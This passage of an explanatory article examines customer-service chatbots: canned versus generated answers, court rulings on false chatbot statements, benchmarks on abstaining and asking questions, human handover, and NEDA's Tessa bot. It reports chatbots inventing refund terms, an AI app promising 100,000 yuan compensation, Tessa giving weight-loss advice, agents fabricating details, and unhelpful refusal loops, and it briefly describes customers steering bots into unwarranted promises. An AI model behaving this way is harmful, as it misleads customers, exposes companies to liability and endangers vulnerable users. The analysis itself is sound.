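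The researchers wanted to save money, and they instructed the small model in its prompt that if the two questions differ significantly in meaning, "you need not constrain yourself closely to the cached response". That is reasonable for general questions, which the small model may answer correctly on its own. If the cached response were a refund clause, the same instruction would let the model depart from the approved policy when the match was worst.

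In a survey with 175 usable responses, students were about as satisfied with the rewritten answers as with new ones from GPT-4o. For the closest matches, they rated 82.6% of the rewritten answers satisfactory, compared with 77.4% of the new ones. But GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose the new answers more than half the time at every level of similarity. Cheema and colleagues nevertheless present its verdicts as confirming the survey. Neither comparison measured how often the rewritten answers were false, and the questions weren't about company policies.

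Xin and Abouelseoud tried to measure errors. They took stored answers that their fine-tuned verifier had rejected and had a DeepSeek model rewrite each one to suit the new question. The same model then judged whether each result was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. They tested 100 answers of each kind from each collection.

| Collection | Judged incorrect: stored answer already fitted | Judged incorrect: stored answer didn't fit |
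|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 58% | 61% |
| Quora questions | 33% | 30% |
| Web searches | 24% | 22% |

These figures are probably too high. When a stored answer already fitted the question, the model hardly had to change it, yet those rewrites weren't rated much more accurate than the others, which suggests that the judging was at fault. The researchers read a sample of the rewrites and found the edits generally good. A person or a model had written each reference answer separately, so a sound rewrite could fail for giving "0.5 kg" where the reference gave a range of 0.5 to 1. The Quora figures are weak evidence about rewriting answers, because that collection contains no answers and the researchers used each stored question as its own answer.

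The sample also contained only answers that the verifier had rejected, so a company that reworded canned responses after confident matches would give the model easier work. But DeepSeek's model had written more than two-thirds of the reference answers for the web searches, so it may have rated its own style too highly there.

Xin and Abouelseoud conclude that rewriting rejected answers brings no net benefit. Their comparison assumes that a newly generated answer is always right, which isn't true in customer service. If RAG gets 9% of questions wrong, rewriting would reduce errors only if fewer than 9% of the rewrites were wrong, and this test can't show how many were wrong. Xin and Abouelseoud also didn't try checking the rewritten answers before sending them.

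When a model rewrites a stored answer, it can keep material that doesn't fit the question. In one case, someone asked for pornographic streaming sites, and the closest stored answer was about software for downloading YouTube videos. The model declined to recommend such sites but then offered general video-downloading tools. In the shop, a chatbot might similarly refuse a refund on socks and then explain how to claim one on boots.

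### Was Air Canada's false answer a canned response?

The best-known legal case about a false chatbot answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

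The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, but according to that page, the policy didn't apply to requests made after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the bot.

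Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this, since the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it made no difference whether false information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The two tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, but the tribunal used $1,630.36, so the damages seem to be $10 too low.)

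The decision doesn't establish how the chatbot worked, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about this. People still often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. An airline spokesperson later described the bot as "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available", according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which fits that description, although some language models were already available. *A Word of Caution*, by the Canadian law firm McMillan, suggests that an inaccurate or outdated script could have caused the error.

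The false answer was therefore probably prewritten, but this relies on the company's account, and the spokesperson's description doesn't rule out every other kind of software. If it was prewritten, approving the wording didn't protect Air Canada or Moffatt. Comparing the answer with the page it linked to would have revealed the error.

McMillan advises companies to test chatbots thoroughly and to consider a simple rule-based bot as a safer option. Such a bot wouldn't invent rules, but its script could still be outdated.

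### Later rulings in Munich and Hangzhou

On 28 May 2026, a German regional court held Google responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers with subscription scams. The court considered these Google's own statements because its AI had reworded the search results and added claims that none of the linked pages made (LG München I, 2026). One page that Google cited as a source didn't mention the publishers.

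Google argued that users could check the summaries by following the links. The court replied that being able to check a statement doesn't normally remove liability for it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check them all. It also thought Google could have compared the summaries with their sources, which Google hadn't done even after the publishers complained. The court issued an interim injunction and did not award damages. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) it intended to appeal.

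The Munich case concerned a company's reputation rather than a promise to a customer, but if German courts apply the same reasoning to customer service, a shop couldn't avoid responsibility for a generated answer by linking to its returns page. A canned response would be even more clearly the shop's own statement, because its staff had written or approved it. The shop would have a better chance of finding a mistake in fixed text before a customer did, but it would be no better protected if it missed the mistake.

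A Chinese court had reached a different result in a case that became public in January 2026. A user asked a general AI app about a university and got false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the app still presented the information as correct and wrote, in City News Service's translation, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about US$14,000). It also suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

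The court held that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't express a legally binding intention, so its promise didn't bind the company that ran it. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service and ask whether the provider was at fault, so an error alone doesn't make the provider liable. In this case, the company had clearly warned users about the app's limits and used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy, according to the Chinese newspaper report *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* ("Is anyone liable when AI gives false information?", 2026).

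The Hangzhou ruling may not excuse a shop's own chatbot. The app in that case answered questions about almost anything, while a shop's bot answers on the shop's behalf about its own goods and prices, so customers have more reason to rely on it. China's Supreme People's Court has also issued national guidance on AI disputes, so other courts may rule differently.

That reasoning would help a company even less with canned responses. The company in Hangzhou could argue that nobody there had meant to promise 100,000 yuan, because the model had produced the sentence by itself. A shop would find it much harder to argue this if its staff had written and approved "We will refund you in full within five days". If an approved answer is out of date, a court looking for fault may therefore ask who was responsible for it and when they last checked it.

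## What should happen to questions that have no approved answer?

When no approved answer fits a question, a chatbot can write its own answer, decline, ask the customer for more detail, or pass the chat to a person. Oracle's prototype always writes an answer, even when the company's documents don't contain one.

Suppose the imaginary shop lets customers pay in three instalments. A customer writes, "I posted the boots back on Monday. On Wednesday you tried to take the second instalment, the payment failed, and now I've got a $12 late fee. Do I have to pay it?" According to the shop's documents, a missed instalment costs $12 and refunds arrive within ten days of a return reaching the warehouse. Nobody has decided what happens when an instalment falls due while returned goods are in the post.

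| Option | Possible reply | Likely error | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Don't worry, we'll cancel the fee when your boots arrive. | Promises something the shop never agreed to | The customer, who ignores the fee, or the shop, which has to honour the promise |
| Decline | Sorry, I can't help with that. | Leaves open a question that staff could settle | The customer, who may pay a fee they don't owe or give up on the shop |
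| Ask | What is your order number? | Asks for a detail that doesn't fill the gap in the policy | The customer, who answers and is no further on |
| Pass to a person | Our billing team will reply today. | Nobody replies, or the reply comes after the next fee | The shop, in staff time, and the customer, in waiting |

Suppose a wrong answer costs the shop $40 on average, and a staff member's time to answer costs $6. The documents don't settle the question, so the model's answer is a guess. If it is wrong half the time, generating an answer costs an average of $20 per customer. Generating is cheaper than using a staff member only if the model is wrong less than 15% of the time (6/40).

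Declining to answer can cost a shop more than passing the customer to a person. If passing a customer on costs $6, and half of the customers who are declined write again and reach a person anyway, declining costs an average of $3 per customer. If one in ten also stops buying from the shop, and the shop loses $50 in profit each time, that adds $5. The total is $8 per customer, compared with $6 for passing everyone to a person at once.

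### Does the model notice that the documents have no answer?

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of three commercial RAG products on 1,000 factual questions, three times each. Every product was given the same 1,000 documents. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so a product that kept to its documents should have declined to answer them.

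| Product | Answered when the documents had no answer | Declined when they had one |
|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 17% | about 10% |
| OpenAI | 22% | about 2% |
| Gemini | 98% | under 1% |

(The last column follows from the published counts.)

When the products did answer, all three were right 97% or 98% of the time, so a buyer comparing only accuracy would see little difference. Eighteen questions are too few to rank the first two products, but Gemini's result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, although OpenAI's product did best on their main score.

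That score gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p scores p − 4(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. With a penalty of k instead of 4, the break-even probability is k/(k + 1), so a company that thinks a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good should require 90% confidence before the chatbot answers.

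Of Gemini's 53 answers to the 18 questions, 33 were right because the model had learned the facts in training, but Do Rosario and colleagues still count them as wrong. That is harsh for public facts but sensible for a shop, because no model can have learned the shop's rule on late fees, especially if the shop hasn't made that rule yet.

The same data allow a rough estimate of when a cautious chatbot scores higher. On questions that the documents covered, Gemini scored about 0.88 and CustomGPT.ai 0.79, because CustomGPT.ai declined so many questions it could have answered. If every answer to an uncovered question were wrong, Gemini would score −3.9 on those questions and CustomGPT.ai −0.7. Gemini's overall lead would then disappear once about 2.6% of questions were uncovered. Many companies probably have a higher share than that, especially among the questions left after canned responses have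 handled the common ones.

To identify questions that have no approved answer, a system has to check whether the passages it retrieves answer the question. Checking only whether the search found anything isn't reliable. Gemini's search attached passages to nearly every question. CustomGPT.ai mostly declined to answer when its search returned nothing, but 98% of its wrong answers to covered questions cited a source.

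### Can a company just tell the model not to guess?

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested models in November 2026 on three-part questions about subjects such as university admissions and visas, supplying text that covered only some of the parts. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the missing parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the models to answer only from the text and to say when the text didn't cover something, reduced the rates to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to withhold 7% of the answers it had, while Claude withheld none.

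Other results are less encouraging. In the test by do Rosario and colleagues, Gemini answered nearly every question even though its instructions told it to stick to the documents and gave it wording for declining. CustomGPT.ai, the most cautious product, never received that wording. In the Indian consumer-complaints study, a stricter prompt hardly helped Llama 3.1 8B, although the same small model improved a lot in Mohammadi's test.

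The prompts may explain part of this. The plain version of the complaints bot was based on an earlier bot from *Grahak-Nyay* (Ganatra, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025). That bot was already instructed to use only the facts supplied and to admit when a question fell outside its documents. If the plain version kept those instructions, the comparison was between a strict prompt and a stricter one. Mohammadi's task was also easier because it used a short text with a clear gap, whereas the complaints bot had to handle a long chat and four retrieved passages.

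Even a model that follows the instruction can make claims stronger than the text supports. In Mohammadi's test, a model turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a statement that the required score was 6.5. The original reviewer flagged added claims of this kind in 2% of the covered parts for Claude and 8% for Llama, but a stronger model reviewing the same answers flagged them in 17% and 19%. The true rate is uncertain because Mohammadi, who labelled some answers by hand, also found these cases hard to judge. The test had only 30 cases, all written by one person.

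In the shop, the model could reword the policy "We usually cancel late fees if a return was already on its way" as "We'll cancel the fee". This would add no new fact, but it would commit the shop to something it only usually does.

### How often are generated service answers wrong?

At LinkedIn and T-Tech, the better agents made unsupported claims in fewer than 1% of the cases tested. Airbnb's new assistant did less well, scoring 88% for keeping to its sources. Zhao and colleagues also ran classifiers for risky replies, which flagged a false promise in 1.2% of replies from both the old and the new system. The classifiers can be wrong, but a false promise about the late fee could cost the shop money.

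Published scores for "faithfulness", or how well an answer agrees with the retrieved text, can make systems look more reliable than they are. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports averages above 0.96 for six set-ups using GPT-5.1, although the worst answer scored 0.667. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), several ways of searching medical texts scored about 0.90. A version that received no text scored 0.978, because the measure checked for contradictions and there was no text to contradict.

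Mohammadi found the opposite fault in another common measure, which counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. Neither measure is suitable for questions without an answer. A company using the first might conclude that guessing is safe, and one using the second might train its chatbot to stop saying when it lacks information.

Checking a draft before the customer sees it can help. When Anaokar and colleagues had the complaints bot's model edit its own draft, flagged serious hallucinations fell from 0.82 to 0.45 per reply. A version that split the draft into separate claims and checked each one had 0.59. But each version was tested in only 30 simulated chats, so even the best one, which split the work among specialised roles, had only four fewer affected chats than the plain version.

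HalluDetect, the detector that produced these counts, raised many false alarms but also missed some hallucinations. On a separate set of chats that people checked, about 55% of its flags were right, and it found about 81% of the real hallucinations when it ran on Llama. If it performed equally well on the simulated chats, the true number per reply would be

flagged × share of flags that are right / share of hallucinations found = 0.82 × 0.55/0.81 ≈ 0.56

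for the plain version and about 0.29 for the best one. Running the detector on GPT-4o-mini raised the share it found to 94%, but nearly half of its flags were still false alarms. Two rival detectors found almost everything, but only about 30% of their flags were right.

A shop could use such a detector to decide when to withhold a generated answer. It would stop many invented answers, but also many correct ones. In one false alarm, HalluDetect flagged an email address because it wasn't in the documents, although the customer had typed it earlier in the chat. It might also wrongly flag a reply that repeated the date of a failed payment.

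### What happens to customers when the bot can't help?

The harm from declining to answer is old and well documented. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, published in 2023 by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes bank customers stuck in "doom loops" of fixed replies with no way to reach a person. One customer couldn't get the virtual assistant to help with a credit-card payment due that day and expected a late fee. Another person, who had received a debt notice by mistake, was repeatedly told to log in but had no account.

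In the first complaint, the customer paid the late fee while the bank saved on staff. The CFPB cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per interaction, so a $12 fee caused by an unhelpful bot equals the savings from about 17 chats. A company that looks only at its own costs doesn't count the fees its customers pay, so it will tend to decline to answer too often.

Billing problems are especially likely to end this way because many are disputes. The CFPB warns that a scripted bot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words, and even then may just repeat the account record that the customer says is wrong. In the shop, a bot that replied "Our records show a missed payment on Wednesday" would be accurate but unhelpful.

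The report is based on complaints, so it can't show how common these loops were, and most of the bots it covers were simple. It does cite a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a person after the chatbot failed.

A refusal does less damage if the customer learns what will happen next. The shop could approve a fixed reply such as, "We don't have an answer to this yet. Our billing team will write to you by Friday, and we won't add any more fees before then." This doesn't commit the shop to anything about the $12, and pausing the fees keeps the problem from getting worse while the customer waits. The software should send the reply only after it has created the ticket and paused the account, so that the reply is true.

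The bot can also answer the parts of a question that have approved answers. It could give the approved text on when refunds arrive and say that only the question about the fee is going to the billing team. Mohammadi's tests suggest that models can separate the parts fairly well when told to.

### Tessa

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a chatbot called Tessa, which researchers had designed to help prevent eating disorders. The researchers chose prewritten replies because they thought generative AI wasn't ready for such vulnerable users. NEDA withdrew Tessa in May 2023 after it gave a user advice on losing weight.

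The prewritten version of Tessa had needed a lot of correction. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa's designers reviewed up to 52,129 user messages. When Tessa asked people what they liked about themselves, one replied that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" When another user gave "Don't eat" as a goal for healthy eating, Tessa praised their hard work.

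Staff had approved those replies, but only as responses to the answers they expected from users. The designers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. They also wrote texts for questions Tessa couldn't answer that said so and sent the user back to the script. By the end, the team found only minor errors. The review took at most 60 hours over six months, plus meetings, which was a modest amount of time for finding replies that could have harmed someone.

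*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI program to judge whether a message was positive or negative. But that program only helped choose between texts that people had written, so it could cause the wrong text to appear but couldn't produce a diet plan.

In 2022, Cass (also known as X2AI), the company that ran the chatbot Tessa, made what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), which carries NPR's reporting, the upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. This allowed Tessa to write replies that its designers had never seen.

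In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It suggested "healthy eating habits", among other ideas, and when she asked for more detail, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. This is ordinary diet advice, but it is dangerous for many of the people Tessa was meant to help. NEDA took the chatbot down less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots.

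NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA agreed to the change. Rauws said it was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar News, NEDA said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". At the end of May, Fortune (2023) still reported the designer's description of Tessa as a program with a limited number of responses.

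The people who had approved Tessa's old replies had not approved the new ones, because the upgrade changed what happened when no approved reply fitted. Before the upgrade, Maxwell would probably have received a message that Tessa had no answer. A company that buys a chatbot should therefore approve what it does when no approved reply fits, as well as the replies themselves. The contract should also forbid the supplier from turning on generated answers without the company's written consent.

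Generative AI may not explain every complaint about Tessa. In October 2022, the chatbot told an expert on eating disorders to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones, advice that can encourage the thinking behind these illnesses. Rauws said this advice was prewritten. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design, denied that her team wrote it. If Rauws is right, someone added a harmful fixed reply without the experts' knowledge, and removing the generative feature would not have prevented it.

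NEDA was also closing its human helpline at the time, though it later said this decision was separate from offering Tessa. A volunteer who tried the Tessa chatbot before the closure told KFF Health News that it gave links unrelated to her questions. Once the helpline closed, users who got a useless answer would have had nobody at NEDA to ask.

### When does it help to ask the customer a question?

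A clarifying question is useful if different answers would lead to different replies. The shop's bot could ask, "Did you post the boots before or after the payment was due?" If the customer posted them afterwards, the ordinary rule on missed instalments applies, and the bot can send the approved text. If the customer posted them before, the bot passes the question to the billing team.

Suppose that 30% of customers with this sort of question turn out to have a covered case. Asking saves 0.3 × $6 = $1.80 in staff time on average, which is probably worth one more message. Asking for an order number saves nothing if the shop still has no rule for that order. (This customer has already said when the payment was due and when the boots were posted, so the bot shouldn't ask at all.)

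Language models seldom ask for clarification when they should. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 666 conversations in six subject areas, including banking and telecoms. Although the prompt told the models to ask for more information if a question was unclear, most guessed what the user meant and answered. They did somewhat better with questions the documents couldn't answer; DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open models often replied that they didn't know. In an earlier version of the test, no model had handled such questions well.

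The search also found fewer of the right passages in banking and telecoms than in the other subjects, perhaps because banks and telecoms companies have many similar pages. A bot may therefore treat a question as having no answer when the search has missed it, which is another reason to let staff see the question.

Zhao and colleagues report that Airbnb's assistant can also respond to an ambiguous message with the wrong policy instead of a clarifying question. For example, "I need to change my trip" could refer to the dates, the guests or the booking itself. They also looked at 6,945 replayed requests for which the old system had shown a particular booking or listing and the new assistant had not picked any. The new assistant asked a clarifying question in only 1.4% of these cases and offered a human agent in 3.9%. It gave a correct general answer in about 48% and a general answer that wasn't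 fully correct in the rest.

Rosenthal and colleagues suggest a sensible way to ask customers what they mean. If a question has two or three likely meanings, the bot can list them with a short answer to each, and the customer may not need to reply. If there are more, the bot can list the meanings without answers, and if there are very many, it can ask an open question. In a hybrid system, the short answers could be canned responses.

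### Missing details and company rules

A customer may also be unable to supply a detail that the company's procedure requires. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested how support agents handle this in 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. The researchers knew which actions the company's rules required in each conversation, and in what order.

An agent that skips an action, adds one or changes the order scores 0 for the whole conversation. Otherwise, its score is the share of details it entered correctly. For example, an agent that takes the right three actions in order and enters five of six details correctly scores 0.83.

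GPT-4o averaged 0.56 when the prompt contained the company's whole procedure. It averaged 0.72 when it received one step at a time and ordinary program code decided which step came next.

| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Customer has every detail and all tools work | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A tool fails | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Customer can't supply a detail | 0.31 | 0.53 |

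The step-by-step design made no difference to GPT-4o on routine requests. It helped when something went wrong, because the code stopped the model from continuing without the result it needed. When the whole procedure was in the prompt, the model often continued anyway. Agents also filled in values from examples in their instructions, such as a credit score of 700 when the customer had given 720.

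Even the better design scored only 0.53 when a detail was missing. Current agents would probably do better, because the models tested are all old now and the program playing the customer sometimes invented details or left early. The scores cover only the agents' actions, so an agent could score well by following every step and still tell the customer something false.

For the late fee, the code could require a matching rule before the bot cancels or confirms a charge. Without one, the bot could only create a ticket and send the holding reply. The model could still write a summary for the billing team.

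### Passing the customer to a person

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent on some of the routine ones. For those routine chats, the AI lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, but made no clear difference to how many customers contacted the company again about the same problem within seven days. Customers seem to have liked the service less without getting worse solutions.

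A person eventually took over 65% of the chats that the AI started. The effect depended on why the person took over. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from the start.

| Reason for the takeover | Share of AI chats | Rating | Repeat contact | Length of chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found the problem was beyond the AI | 44% | No clear change | No clear change | +19% |
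| Software detected a frustrated customer | 9% | −0.93 | +6 points | +41% |
| Worker chose to step in | 12% | −0.52 | −3 points (may be chance) | +10% |
| No takeover | 35% | −0.86 | No clear change | −65% |

When the software detected that the AI could not handle a problem, the handover added some time but apparently did not reduce quality. Handing over a customer who was already frustrated worked much worse. Those handovers tended to come late in the chat, and the workers then replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers had given up on these customers.

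The experiment randomly assigned workers but not the reasons for a takeover. The frustrated customers probably had harder problems than the people they were matched with, many of whom may never have become frustrated. That would make late handovers look worse than they are. Only 17% of all chats received a rating, and the AI is more than two years old.

The results still favour passing a question to staff as soon as the system finds no approved answer and no document that settles it. The late fee question is a good candidate because the difficulty is clear from the first message. If the bot instead generates an answer, gets a complaint, apologises and tries again, the billing team will have to deal with an angry customer as well as the billing problem.

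More handovers would mean more work for staff, but a bot can avoid offering them unnecessarily. In Airbnb's live trial, the new assistant offered to connect customers to staff in 2.5% of its replies, down from 9.6%. The share of cases that reached a person fell only slightly, from 8.6% to 8.2%, so most of the offers it cut had apparently not been leading to a handover.

Questions on some subjects should go to a person even when the bot's confidence is high. Airbnb's software does this for identity checks and safety problems. Zhao and colleagues note that a guest who can't get into a rental may need a person even if a help article covers the subject. A shop could do the same for injuries, suspected fraud and threats of legal action.

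### Deliberate manipulation

Some customers will try to get an answer they aren't entitled to. They may steer the generator into writing a promise, word a message so that it matches a more favourable canned response, or give ratings that push a threshold up or down. Fixed text stops them from changing an approved refund clause to offer more money, but they may still be able to make the system send the clause in the wrong case, or avoid it and reach the generator. If a model rephrases the clause or blends it with other text, customers can influence the wording too.

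The safest arrangement gives the chatbot no control over money or accounts. Ordinary code should check the customer's records before any refund, and staff should approve changes to thresholds. Airbnb's fixed list of actions and automatic handovers serve this purpose, but they only limit the damage from the assistant's weaknesses. When Airbnb's testers tried 24 of the weaknesses they had found in the new assistant on the old one, all 24 were there too, so the redesign had not removed them.
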